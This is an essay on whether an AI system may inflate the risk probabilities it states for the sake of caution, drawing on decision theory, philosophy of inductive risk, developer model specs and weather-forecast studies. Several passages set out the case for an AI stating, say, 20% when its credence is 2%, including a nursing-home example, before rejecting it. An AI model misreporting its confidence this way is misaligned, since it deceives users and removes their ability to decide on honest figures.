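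The collider had been running for five years when two other researchers found a gap in its safety case. The case relied partly on the Earth and Moon having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but nobody could have observed an Earth that had not survived. After correcting for this, the researchers still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so the formula needs a separate probability of catastrophe if the argument fails.

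The correction raises these estimates only because they start so close to zero, and it would lower an estimate of 99.9999% in the same way. The credence itself has changed, though from outside this can look like hedging towards the middle. The correction makes little difference to ordinary risks. A 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed can raise a calculated risk of 2% to 2.1% at most. Raising it to 20% would require at least an 18% chance of a flaw, even if a flaw made the harm certain.

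The hardest number to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit we have very little idea what it should be for colliders. In the first example, changing it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 raises the answer from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. A system that picked high values for this number only when the question was about danger would be shading its answers while appearing to correct for error.

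Ord and colleagues suggest finding independent arguments for the same conclusion, because the theory or arithmetic behind any one argument may be wrong. The first argument in a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, for example, was that any black holes it made would evaporate. If they did not, they could be dangerous only if they rapidly shed their electric charge, which current physics suggests they could not do. If that was wrong too, the survival of dense stars ruled out the remaining dangerous cases. Pessimistic inputs alone are not enough, because they do not fix a faulty theory or calculation. Setting a minimum probability for every danger would not solve the problem either. Ord and colleagues note that nobody could run a lottery if people could not correctly judge chances below one in a million.

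Ord and colleagues think this extra analysis is worth doing only when the stakes are very high. An additional one in a million chance of a billion deaths warrants it, but the same chance of a house fire does not. So a model may honestly give a different probability when the stakes rise if it has done more checking and that checking could have either raised or lowered its estimate.

### Whether a cautious attitude can justify a cautious belief

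Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, makes the best philosophical case for letting caution shape a credence. He starts from William James's remark that believing truths and avoiding errors are separate goals. Pettigrew thinks people can rationally differ in which goal they care about more.

Pettigrew measures accuracy with a strictly proper score, such as the Brier score, so attitudes to risk cannot move a credence that someone already has. But before any evidence arrives, there is no credence to calculate an expected score with, so he uses a rule that needs no probabilities. It sorts the possible scores for each candidate prior from best to worst, gives each place in the order a weight, and picks the prior with the best weighted total. A cautious person puts more weight on the worst scores.

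Suppose the only question is whether the medicines interact. A prior of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 either way, where lower is better. A prior of 70% scores 0.09 if they interact and 0.49 if they do not. Someone who looks only at the worst case therefore chooses 50%. Someone who puts a weight of 70% on the better score and 30% on the worse one prefers the prior of 70%, because its weighted average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A prior of 30% has the same weighted average, so they may choose either.

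Even if Pettigrew is right, his theory doesn't justify shading. The cautious person ends up at 50%, not at the more alarming number, and the adventurous one may lean towards danger or safety. The only risk in his theory is inaccuracy, so harm to the patient is not part of the calculation.

He also thinks people should update their priors by Bayes' rule, and that it is irrational for them to calculate their way to a different credence without new evidence. He discusses W. K. Clifford's story of a shipowner who talks himself into trusting an old ship because repairs would be expensive, and the passengers drown. The shipowner breaks this rule, and so would an AI system that talked itself into expecting danger.

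Pettigrew's remarks about choosing for other people lend more support to cautious AI. He imagines leading a friend along a mountain path in mist. He would risk going on to the summit, but he knows the friend would turn back, so he thinks it would be wrong to go on. He suggests we may have a similar duty to consider other people's attitudes to epistemic risk when we set the credences behind decisions that affect them. A chatbot advises very many people, some extremely averse to being wrong, so it might have reason to start from a cautious prior.

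A uniform prior can make it impossible to learn from experience. Schwarz's blog post *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality* describes a castaway who sees 17 birds on an island, all green. The castaway should expect the next bird to be green. But a castaway who started by giving equal probability to every possible sequence of colours has learned nothing about the next bird, because sequences that continue with blue or red are still as probable as the one that continues with green. In Pettigrew's theory, even fairly mild aversion to risk leads to this kind of prior.

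After a thousand patients had taken both medicines safely, a model that began by giving equal probability to every sequence of "harmed" and "unharmed" patients would still assign a 50% chance of harm to the next patient. A model that began by giving equal probability to every possible *rate* of harm would assign about 0.1%. Either starting point could be called neutral, but only the second leads to an estimate that is useful to a patient.

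Pettigrew accepts that his theory permits this kind of scepticism. He considers a version of his rule that compares priors by how well they would do under each possible set of objective chances, and in his examples this version restores learning. Schwarz replies that this version works only if someone has already excluded strange possibilities, such as chances that change from one draw to the next.

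Babic (2025), reviewing *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, objects that people cannot choose their beliefs the way they choose actions. He would use epistemic risk only to assess credences. A credence of 90% is risky because its Brier score will be 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false, whereas a credence of 50% scores 0.25 either way. An assessor can use this difference to see how much accuracy is at risk, but not to decide which credence to adopt.

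Schwarz's follow-up, *An alternative model of permissivism about epistemic risk*, suggests that rational people should all give low credence to sceptical possibilities, but that the rules of good reasoning may not fix exactly how low. A range of probabilities would then be reasonable for the same evidence.

### A range has two worst cases

Economists have studied how to act on such a range since Daniel Ellsberg described a preference that a single probability cannot explain. Many people would sooner bet on a red ball from an urn that they know is half red and half black than from an urn with an unknown mixture, and they feel the same about betting on black. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that fits this behaviour. A person keeps a set of probabilities P and values each action a by the member of the set that makes it look worst:

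value of a = the lowest expected payoff of a, over all p in P.

They then choose the action with the highest value.

Suppose the evidence supports anything from 20% to 50% for some event. A bet that pays £100 if the event happens is worth £20 in the worst case, when the probability is 20%. The opposite bet, which pays £100 if the event does not happen, is worth £50 in the worst case, when the probability is 50%. No single probability gives both values, because 20% would make the second bet worth £80 and 50% would make the first worth £50. An insurer on the old prudent basis likewise needed two death rates, 1.2% for life cover and 0.8% for annuities. A system that wanted to state the cautious number would first have to know which side of the bet its listener was on.

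Even a listener's losses may not settle it. Suppose a precaution brings a loss of 4 whatever happens and an unprevented harm brings a loss of 10. With the same range, the worst case is 4 with the precaution and 10 × 50% = 5 without it, so the rule selects the precaution. The result changes if each loss is instead measured as the shortfall from the best action in that situation, as in the table for the pharmacist. The precaution then has a loss of 4 only if there was no harm to prevent, and its worst case is 4 × 80% = 3.2. Doing nothing has a loss of 6 if the harm occurs, and its worst case is 6 × 50% = 3, so the rule selects doing nothing. With any single probability, the two versions select the same action.

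The experiments in *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) indicate that models with several priors explain people's choices under uncertainty better than models limited to a uniform prior. However, the more flexible models could not have scored worse, and the finding does not show how people should choose. Researchers have also begun to use sets of probabilities with AI. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) defines such a set for a language model, then defines a rule for committing to an answer.

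In Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, the range represents what the person believes, and the caution comes from choosing by the worst case. A less cautious person could use the middle of the same range. A proposed guardrail for AI agents works similarly, evaluating an action by the worst plausible hypothesis. But a developer can still hide caution in the range by making it wider than the evidence warrants. If the upper limit on the probability of every danger were 90%, the worst-case rule would recommend almost any precaution.

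### Separate figures for evidence and ignorance

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) argues that experts on AI catastrophe should not have to express their views as a single probability. The brief, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains two older measures. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and *plausibility* is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. The gap between them is ignorance.

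His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have one, so Plausibility is 4/6. If the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability is 1/3. Someone who gave each hidden side an even chance of a star would say 5/12, so even here a single probability requires an assumption about the hidden sides.

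Lohn applies this to a study in which sceptics put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a more worried group put it at 25%. He calculates the probability as the evidence for divided by the total evidence for and against. The two groups' probabilities could then differ by a factor of 250 even if they had the same Belief.

| | Evidence for (Belief) | Evidence against | Unknown | Probability | Plausibility |
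| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Worried group | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

Nobody asked the groups for these figures, and Lohn thinks their stated reasons suggest that their Beliefs really did differ. He argues that a single probability can't show whether people disagree about the evidence for a catastrophe, the evidence against it, or how much is unknown. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for the probability and also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

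Combining estimates from several experts is less straightforward. If one expert gives 15% for and 85% against, and another gives 20% for and 80% against, Dempster's rule, an established method, puts both Belief and Plausibility at 4.2%. Yager's rule, which counts the conflict between experts as ignorance, gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that this is an important shortcoming. He also accepts that the new measures may be no more accurate than probabilities, since experts would still be putting numbers on things they don't know.

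A system could shade its answer here too. Lohn expects the high degree of ignorance about AI to produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" that could prompt stronger policies. A system that answered "99.85%" and left out the 0.05% would be choosing the most frightening of several true figures. It needs to give both and explain what each means.

### How far the number would move

A simpler proposal is to state one probability and say how much it would change with more evidence, which people call its *resilience*. A fair coin landing heads and a team winning an unfamiliar sporting event might both get 50%, but an hour's reading would hardly change the first estimate and might change the second a lot.

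In the medicine example, the model's 2% depends on whether newer findings have overturned the studies it has read. Suppose the current package leaflet would settle that. The model could answer, "About 2%. If the leaflet has a warning, which I think is 5% likely, I would say 30%, and otherwise about 0.5%." The average of the possible later credences, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the present one. If a model states 20% but expects the leaflet to bring that down to 2% on average, its credence is already 2% and it has shaded its stated figure upward. A developer can test this by giving the model the leaflets for many pairs and checking whether its answers change as often, and as much, as it predicted.

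Knowing how resilient a probability is also helps the user decide whether to look further. Given only the 2%, the person whose threshold was 10% should take the second medicine. But if a warning in the leaflet would raise the probability to 30%, it is worth reading the leaflet first, as long as doing so is less than a tenth as bad for them as needlessly omitting the medicine. If thousands of patients had already taken the same pair and the leaflet would barely change the 2%, the person could skip it.

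## Whether stating a probability is itself a decision

A defender of shading can reject the line between estimating a risk and deciding what to do about it. The argument goes like this:

1. Stating "2%" is an action. The system could have stated another number, or none.
2. People act on what they hear, so the choice of number has consequences, and a number that is too low may do much more harm than one that is too high.
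3. Anyone who chooses between actions should choose the one with the best expected consequences.
4. The system should therefore choose the number for its consequences, and will often have reason to state more than its credence.

It is hard to deny that stating a probability is an action with consequences. Someone who wants to keep estimates separate from decisions has to argue either that honesty limits what speakers may do for the sake of good results, or that stating their actual credence brings the best results.

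Since the 1950s, philosophers of science have argued about a closely related problem they call *inductive risk*, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence.

### Rudner's drugs and belt buckles

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that moral judgements are part of scientific method. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. That depends on how serious a mistake would be. They should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic substance than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

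Under the formula for the action threshold, if wrongly passing the buckles is four times as bad as wrongly scrapping them, the scientist should pass them if the probability of a defect is below 20%. If wrongly passing the drug is 9,999 times as bad as wrongly scrapping it, the scientist should pass it only if the probability of poison is below 0.01%.

Rudner saw the same judgement in statistics, where researchers must choose a significance level before they can accept or reject a hypothesis. He quoted a textbook's remark that there was "nothing sacred" about the usual levels. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had asked them the question that way.

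All of this is a reason to move the threshold, not to change a probability. Rudner also thought that scientists who make these value judgements unconsciously leave part of their method "scientifically out of control". He thought objectivity required being precise about which value judgements an inquiry contains, so hiding a safety margin inside a probability would fail his standard.

### Jeffrey's vaccine

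Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis means weighing how bad an error would be, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all, because they cannot know how bad an error would be. For example, a scientist can't tell from the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys.

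Suppose a batch has a 0.5% probability of containing live virus. A physician should refuse it if that probability is above 0.01%, and a vet should refuse it if it is above 5%. If both follow a scientist's verdict, the physician makes the wrong choice when the scientist accepts the batch as safe, and the vet does when the scientist rejects it. Jeffrey pointed out that always using the strictest standard gives the wrong answer for everyone with less at stake. He thought the scientist should give both of them the probability and let each decide.

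The one alternative he allowed was for the scientist to make a separate decision for each use. A scientist writing a journal article can hardly do that, but a chatbot talks to one person at a time and can ask whether the patient is a child or a monkey. It can then give different advice in each case while stating the same probability of 0.5%.

Jeffrey also considered the statistician Abraham Wald's rule of choosing the policy whose worst case is least bad. Wald had shown that, under fairly weak conditions, someone who follows this rule behaves as if they held the least favourable prior. Which prior is least favourable depends on what a person stands to lose, so the physician and the vet might behave as if they held different beliefs about the same vaccine. Jeffrey objected that such rules presuppose "a great sensitivity on the part of Nature to human likes and dislikes". He accepted that extreme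 caution is sometimes wise, but said nobody had explained when.

He wasn't satisfied with his own solution either. It needed a theory of how evidence determines a probability, and he thought it would be hard to apply even with one. It also didn't look much like science, since textbooks on electrodynamics present Maxwell's equations as laws, without attaching probabilities to them.

### Rudner's answer

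Rudner had already considered the idea that scientists should only report probabilities. He replied that determining a probability is "nothing more than the acceptance" of another hypothesis, that the probability has this value. If so, reporting a probability still requires a value judgement. Before our model can state a probability of 2%, it has to decide that this figure is well enough supported, and how much support is enough depends on what happens if the figure is wrong.

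Jeffrey answered that it is not the job of scientists to accept hypotheses of any kind, including hypotheses about probabilities. But he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view, and conceded that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

Rudner's reply seems wrong about having a credence and partly right about stating one. If a model had to accept "my credence is 2%" before having that credence, it would need a further acceptance to support the first, and so on. Its doubts about the studies behind the 2% are already part of the credence, so they don't need a separate decision. But the model, or its developer, does decide what to say, how long to look for evidence and how precisely to answer.

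Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, completes Rudner's reply by distinguishing private from public decisions. Suppose a government form lets a scientist tick only "low risk", meaning below 10%, or "high risk", and the scientist's credence is a vague 8 to 12%. The evidence doesn't settle which box to tick, so it seems reasonable for the scientist to consider which mistake would be worse. Values then affect the answer, but how much they can change it depends on how coarse the options are. A chatbot that answers in whole percentages can round 2.5% to 2% or 3%, but not to 20%.

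### Choosing the number for its consequences

Suppose we grant that the system should state whichever probability has the best consequences. Its credence is q, and it doesn't know t, the probability above which the user should take the precaution. If the system states q, a user who takes that number at face value will take the precaution exactly when q is above t. Judged by q, that is the right decision whatever t is.

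If the system states a number s above its credence q, it changes the choices only of users whose thresholds are between q and s, and by its own estimate it makes all of them worse off. Suppose its credence is 2% and it states 20%. Users with thresholds of 1% or 30% act as they would have if told 2%, but those with thresholds of 5%, 10% or 15% take a precaution whose burden outweighs its expected benefit. A system that chooses its number to benefit users like these should therefore state its credence. Justifying shading by its consequences requires further assumptions about the audience.

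One such assumption is that people misread honest numbers, which experiments could test. Another is that the user's threshold ignores losses to other people. Suppose a person with a mild fever is about to visit a nursing home and asks how likely they are to be infectious. The model's credence is 10%. The visitor is thinking mainly about missing an afternoon out, and would stay at home only if the figure were above 30%. Including the residents' losses would lower the threshold to 2%. If the model says "35%", the visitor stays at home and the residents are safer.

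This is probably the best case for shading, and the result about thresholds doesn't cover it. But the model can instead say "10%, which is much too high for a nursing home" and refuse to help arrange the visit. Stating "35%" does better only if the visitor would ignore the honest advice but believe the false number. That belief depends on the visitor's trust that such numbers are honest, and a system that exploited this trust whenever other people were at risk would gradually lose it.

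### Douglas and Betz on uncertain estimates

Scientists make many value judgements long before they state a result. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, is among the philosophers who think scientists should stop trying to keep all such judgements out of their work. Her main example elsewhere is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer. Scientists have to choose a significance level, interpret ambiguous data, and pick either a model with a safe dose or one in which any dose does some harm. If they wrongly conclude that dioxins are dangerous, regulators may shut down useful businesses, while the opposite mistake leaves the public exposed. Because people rely on scientists' authority, Douglas holds scientists responsible for the foreseeable results of such mistakes.

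She doesn't think they can escape by stating their uncertainty, because they still have to judge whether that statement is accurate enough. She writes, "The judgment that some uncertainty is not important is always a moral judgment." *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) quotes this passage in order to answer it.

Even so, Douglas's view gives little support to shading. She accepts using values to decide how much evidence is enough, but objects to using them in place of evidence in scientific reasoning. A developer could therefore consider how bad a missed interaction would be when deciding how many studies a model must check. But if the model finishes checking with a credence of 2% and states 20%, it is treating how bad the harm would be as if it were evidence for the harm.

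Betz replies that the argument from inductive risk works only if scientists have to deliver unhedged claims, such as "dioxins cause cancer". They can instead report what follows from each plausible model, or say "if we accept this rate of error, we find that...". If they weaken a claim enough, they reach one as secure as "plutonium is toxic" or "Africa is larger than Australia". Such claims could still be wrong in principle, but policymakers don't need to worry about that.

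He also thinks Jeffrey and later writers were too quick to assume that stating uncertainty means giving a probability. He takes as his model the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its authors, which distinguishes six states of knowledge. The table lists these states, with an invented statement about the two medicines for each.

| State of knowledge | What a chatbot could say |
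| --- | --- |
| The process is poorly understood | "Nobody has studied this pair." |
| The direction is known, but not the size | "The second medicine raises the risk, but nobody knows by how much." |
| An order of magnitude | "Nearer 1 in 100 than 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000." |
| A range | "Between 0.5% and 5%." |
| A probability | "About 2%." |
| A full distribution | "About 2%, and very probably between 1% and 4%." |

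A model that can't support "about 2%" can therefore make a weaker statement from higher up the table, so it doesn't have to choose a number for safety.

Weaker statements have consequences too. The IPCC's 2007 report projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but left out possible rapid changes in ice flow because scientists did not understand them well enough. The report explained the omission, but anyone who saw only the range could have taken 59 centimetres for the worst case. Reporting only what is well established can make a danger look smaller, so the omission has to be stated as prominently as the number. Betz also acknowledges the worry that people might ignore very careful advice or make worse decisions because of it. He says that such harm, if real, would itself be a reason against giving such advice, but he found no detailed evidence of it.

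Someone also has to decide how secure a claim must be before scientists report it as fact. The philosopher Stephen John argues for setting that standard in public and then keeping it fixed. A public statement reaches people with different values, so a scientist who adjusts the standard to suit one group will mislead another. A fixed, demanding standard lets all of them rely on what scientists assert. Society may have moral reasons for choosing the standard, as it does for requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt in criminal trials, but jurors don't reconsider those reasons for each defendant.

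This suits a chatbot with millions of users. Its developer can make the value judgement once, in a published rule about what the model's numbers mean, so the model doesn't have to make it in every conversation. A demanding standard for plain assertions could suppress a warning about a danger with a 30% probability. A fixed rule for reporting probabilities avoids this problem because the model can state "30%" without asserting that the danger is real.

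A political argument supports the same conclusion. Betz starts from the idea that experts who build their own values into their findings take decisions away from elected governments and individuals. Bright (2017), in *Du Bois’ Democratic Defence of the Value Free Ideal*, finds a related argument in the work of the sociologist W.E.B. Du Bois, based on the place of science in a democracy. *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* proposes that a scientific claim should count in public justification only if shared standards support it. People who disagree about how much caution is worthwhile can still agree on how to check whether about 2% of such pairs interact, but they have no shared standard for raising the stated figure to 20% out of caution.

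### Accepting a claim without believing it

Rudner and Jeffrey both used "accept" for something that is hard to place between believing and acting. Around 1990, the philosophers L. Jonathan Cohen and Michael Bratman separately drew a helpful distinction between belief and acceptance. On Cohen's account, to *believe* a claim is to be disposed to feel that it is true, which people can't simply choose to do. To *accept* it is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think. People can choose what to accept, including things they don't believe, as when a defence lawyer accepts a client's innocence for the length of a trial.

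In Bratman's example, he is planning a building project and wants to know whether he has enough money to do all the work at once or should split it into two stages. Each subcontractor gives him a range of likely costs. Feeling cautious, he takes it for granted that the total will be at the top of the range, and plans on that basis. But he would reason differently if someone offered him a bet on the actual cost that the closest guess would win.

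Suppose there are three subcontractors, each expects to charge between £20,000 and £30,000, and Bratman has £85,000. He plans for £90,000, which is more than he has, so he splits the project. In the bet he might guess £75,000. He can do both without changing his mind about the cost or contradicting himself. If his bank asks what the work will cost, he can truthfully say "I'm budgeting for £90,000", but saying "it will cost £90,000" would present a premise of his plan as his belief.

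Bratman thinks our beliefs should fit together into one consistent picture, but what we accept can vary with the context. This explains how the actuary using the old prudent basis for insurance could sensibly assume both 120 and 80 deaths among the same people. The actuary could not have believed both figures, but could accept each as a premise for a separate plan.

The distinction also settles part of the dispute between Rudner and Jeffrey. Rudner was right that what we should accept depends on how serious an error would be, and Jeffrey was right that nobody can say how serious it is until they know the purpose. A cautious AI system can accept that two medicines interact, meaning that it plans as if they do and won't add both to a patient's order without a check. But if the patient asks how likely an interaction is, they are asking about the system's belief.

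### Whether a shaded number is a lie

By a common definition, people lie when they say something they believe is false and intend the listener to believe it. Most listeners take "there's a 20% chance" to be the speaker's actual estimate, so whether a shaded number is a lie depends largely on what the listener knows about the shading.

If the practice is secret, a speaker who deliberately says "20%" with a credence of 2% is lying, though perhaps out of kindness. The listener ends up with a false belief about the speaker's estimate, as the speaker intended, even if the probability itself is neither true nor false because the medicines either interact or they don't. With a language model, it may be unclear who, if anyone, intended this. If the model picked up the habit in training and nobody chose it, perhaps nobody has lied, even though the number misleads. A developer who discovers the habit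 and leaves it in place can no longer claim that nobody chose it.

Now suppose the chatbot's help page says "our risk figures err on the side of caution", without saying by how much. Someone who has read this won't take 20% for the best estimate, so the chatbot isn't lying to them. But they know only that the best estimate is lower, so if their threshold is 10%, they still can't tell which side of it they are on. Europe's old rules on prudent valuation were just as vague and left supervisors with the same difficulty. Many users never open the help page, and for them the effect is the same as if the practice were secret, so a developer who relies on this kind of notice should put it next to the number.

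The chatbot could also disclose the size of the adjustment by saying, "My estimate is 2%. With a safety margin, it is 20%." This is honest, and it is the same as an insurer's explicit margin. Users can choose which figure to use, so the shading no longer affects anyone who would not have agreed to it.

Some cautious numbers don't mislead anyone because people understand them as limits rather than estimates. Drivers take a bridge sign reading "maximum weight 10 tonnes" as a limit with a safety margin, not as a prediction that the bridge will collapse under 11. An AI system could give cautious instructions in the same way, such as "treat this pair of drugs as unsafe until a pharmacist has checked it". It can't easily add a margin to a percentage chance, because people already use those to state estimates.

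### Murphy's rule for forecasters

Weather forecasters have mostly assumed that shading is wrong. Jolliffe says in *The impenetrable hedge* that people usually take it as evident that hedging is undesirable, and forecasters use "hedging" in a broad sense that includes shading.

Murphy argued that a forecast is consistent with the forecaster's judgement only if it states the uncertainty in that judgement. Brown, in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, quotes his remark that ignoring uncertainty "represents an extreme form of inconsistency" and generally causes the largest possible loss of quality and value. Murphy thus expected consistency and value to fall together, whereas the defender of shading hoped to gain value by giving up some consistency. But his remark is about forecasters who say "rain" when they mean 70%, so it doesn't show that every small adjustment makes users worse off.

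Brooks and Doswell (1996) point out that consistency is the only one of Murphy's three kinds of goodness that the forecaster fully controls, and that others find it hard to verify. They couldn't assess it in their own work because they had no access to the forecasters' judgements. A person who secretly shades their probabilities is therefore unlikely to be caught on any particular day. A language model is easier to check, with the kind of test Yamin and colleagues used.

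### What the developers ask for

Anthropic describes *Claude's Constitution* as "the final authority on our vision for Claude". Its rule against conveying more or less confidence than Claude has forbids stating a probability of 20% when Claude's credence is 2%, even with a good motive. Anthropic also warns that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution's ideals.

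OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, and its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the guidance now rests on five underlying values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty and transparency as being "truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about". Another value, minimising harm, includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Stating a probability is one of those actions, so the two values together raise Rudner's problem again. A third value, strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves, favours stating the honest number. As Newsroom America describes them, none of the values permits a model to change a probability for the sake of safety.

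OpenAI's rules may have a gap in how firmly they apply. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a post about an earlier version, lists "Do not lie" as a user-level rule and "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, the weakest kind of default. Explicit instructions could also override the default on honesty in the 2025 version. That is harmless if a user asks for figures with a safety factor built in, because the user knows about the adjustment. Read literally, though, the rules might also allow a company that builds a medical app on the model to have it give patients inflated risk estimates without their knowledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, so the gap may well remain.

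## What listeners do with shaded numbers

Shading can only help people who would misuse an honest probability and who don't know that the system has raised the number. Suppose a system has a credence of 5% in some risk but states 20%, and three people read it. For Anna and Ben, a precaution is worthwhile if the risk is above 3%, but Ben treats any risk below 15% as zero. Carla finds the precaution more of a burden, so for her it is worthwhile only above 10%.

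| | Should they act? | Told "5%" | Told "20%" and believe it | Told "20%" and know it means 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | Yes | Acts | Acts | Acts |
| Ben | Yes | Does not act | Acts | Does not act |
| Carla | No | Does not act | Acts | Does not act |

Listeners who know about the shading correct the stated 20% back to 5%, so Ben loses his protection. If nobody knows, the shading helps Ben but misleads Carla into taking a needless precaution. If a missed harm is equally bad for both of them, Carla's expected loss is about 2.7 times Ben's expected gain, so the shading does more good than harm only if people like Ben outnumber people like Carla by more than about 2.7 to 1.

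In most audiences, some people know that a forecast has been shaded and others don't. Two managers of neighbouring roads could read the same forecast of 20%, and one might divide it by four and plan for 5% while the other plans for 20%. The first would think the second wasteful and be thought careless in return. Someone who has learned to divide by four may also do it to an honest 20% from another source, and ignore a danger that called for action.

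So the practical case for shading depends on how many people are like Ben, and on how long they go on believing the numbers.

### Rain forecasts that ran wet

Weather forecasts are useful for studying shaded numbers because anyone with a rain gauge can check them the same day. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, collected about 169,000 forecasts from the American channel's website over 14 months and compared them with rainfall in 42 places. The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain in 4,930 same-day forecasts, more than a quarter of the same-day total, and it rained on 5.5% of those occasions.

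Forecasters call this a wet bias. Averaged over all same-day forecasts, the stated chance was 5 percentage points too high, and almost 9 points too high between April and September. But same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were accurate enough to take at face value. A viewer who noticed the error at 20% and began dividing every forecast by four would have turned an accurate 40% into 10%.

Bickel and Kim suggest that the bias in The Weather Channel's forecasts came from the way its software adjusted probabilities. Staff did not edit the probabilities directly. They changed a description, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and the software then made the smallest changes to the underlying figures that would fit the new words. It seems to have treated all chances of precipitation below 30% much the same, because they all counted as dry. Caution is another possible explanation,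 since Murphy noted that forecasters tend to predict bad weather too often because a missed storm seems worse than a false alarm. But if Bickel and Kim are right, nobody chose the bias or could have told viewers how to correct for it.

Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, repeated the exercise with almost 13 million forecasts from three providers at 734 weather stations. The Weather Channel's bias in next-day forecasts had shrunk from 6.4 points to 0.6 in the warmer months but grown from 1.4 points to 3.2 in the cooler months. Their data table shows that a stated 20% in California and Nevada meant rain about 16% of the time across all the lead times they checked. They did not recheck same-day forecasts, where the problem had been worst.

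Their figures for the government's National Weather Service erred the other way, by 2 to 6 points, partly because the Service's summary page never showed a 0% chance of rain and seldom showed 10%. Bickel and colleagues counted a blank as zero, as they thought most users would. A forecaster who omits small risks can therefore mislead people too.

None of this tells us what viewers did with the numbers. For that, researchers have mostly used experiments.

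### Salting the roads

*Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) reports experiments in which students managed a road company through a virtual winter. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes them in detail. Each night the student could spend $1,000 on salt, or spend nothing and pay a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting therefore had the lower expected cost whenever the chance of freezing was above 1,000/6,000, or about 17%.

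All 304 participants in the first experiment saw a forecast temperature. Some also saw the chance of freezing, as a percentage or as a number of "days like this" out of 100. Others got a computer's advice on whether to salt, based on the correct threshold. The shortfall in the table is how much more a participant's choices were expected to cost than the best possible choices. The last two columns cover only nights when the chance of freezing was close to the threshold.

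| Shown with the temperature | Average shortfall per night | Salted needlessly (chance 10–16%) | Failed to salt (chance 17–23%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $330 | 30% | 51% |
| Advice | $293 | 22% | 51% |
| Percentage | $223 | 10% | 65% |
| Days out of 100 | $205 | 21% | 54% |

Honest probabilities led to better decisions overall, and participants who saw them trusted the forecasts more. This is evidence that ordinary people can use probabilities. However, the table covers only participants who began with the more accurate of two sets of forecasts. Among those who began with the less accurate set, the format made no significant difference, and their trust stayed lower even after the forecasts improved.

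The last column is the best evidence for shading in these experiments. When the chance of freezing was just high enough to justify salt, people who saw an honest percentage failed to salt on 65% of nights, compared with 51% for people who saw no probability. They behaved like Ben, and the 20 of them who described a cut-off put it at 31% on average, almost twice the right figure.

A developer who knew this could multiply the odds by 2.2, so that a 17% chance of freezing was stated as 31%. The average participant would then start salting at the right point, at least until they noticed that nights marked "31%" froze only 17% of the time. But people's cut-offs varied, with a standard deviation of 8 points. Someone who already salted at 22% would now start when the real chance was 12%, while someone who waited for 39% would still wait until the real chance was about 22%.

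The payment scheme probably encouraged some of the gambling. Students received $1 for every $1,000 they had left above $24,000, the balance that salting every night would leave, and lost nothing for finishing below it. Taking risks could therefore only increase their pay, since the safest strategy earned nothing. Every group was paid this way, so the scheme doesn't explain the differences between formats, but it makes the 65% a poor guide to how people treat real dangers.

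Even so, a defender of caution can point out that a student who ignored the forecasts and salted every night would have had an average shortfall of only $38, far less than any of the four groups. If the aim is to avoid losses when people decide badly, a simple cautious rule for action would have worked better than honest information, though shaded information might not have matched the rule.

To test whether advice could fix the mistakes near the threshold, LeClerc ran a second experiment in which some participants were told how the computer had calculated its advice, including the 17% rule, but did not see the nightly probabilities. Their decisions were no better overall. A third experiment, with 178 participants, gave some of them both the advice and the probability. The expected cost of their decisions was $1,034 a night when the probability was expressed as a percentage and $1,054 when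 it was expressed as days out of 100, compared with $1,121 for people who saw only the temperature.

LeClerc concludes that combining advice with honest percentages keeps the advantages of both, but the error rates only partly support this. People who saw both cut needless salting from 27% to 17%. They were not clearly better at noticing a modest danger, since they still failed to salt on 60% of the nights just above the threshold, against 55% for people who saw only the temperature.

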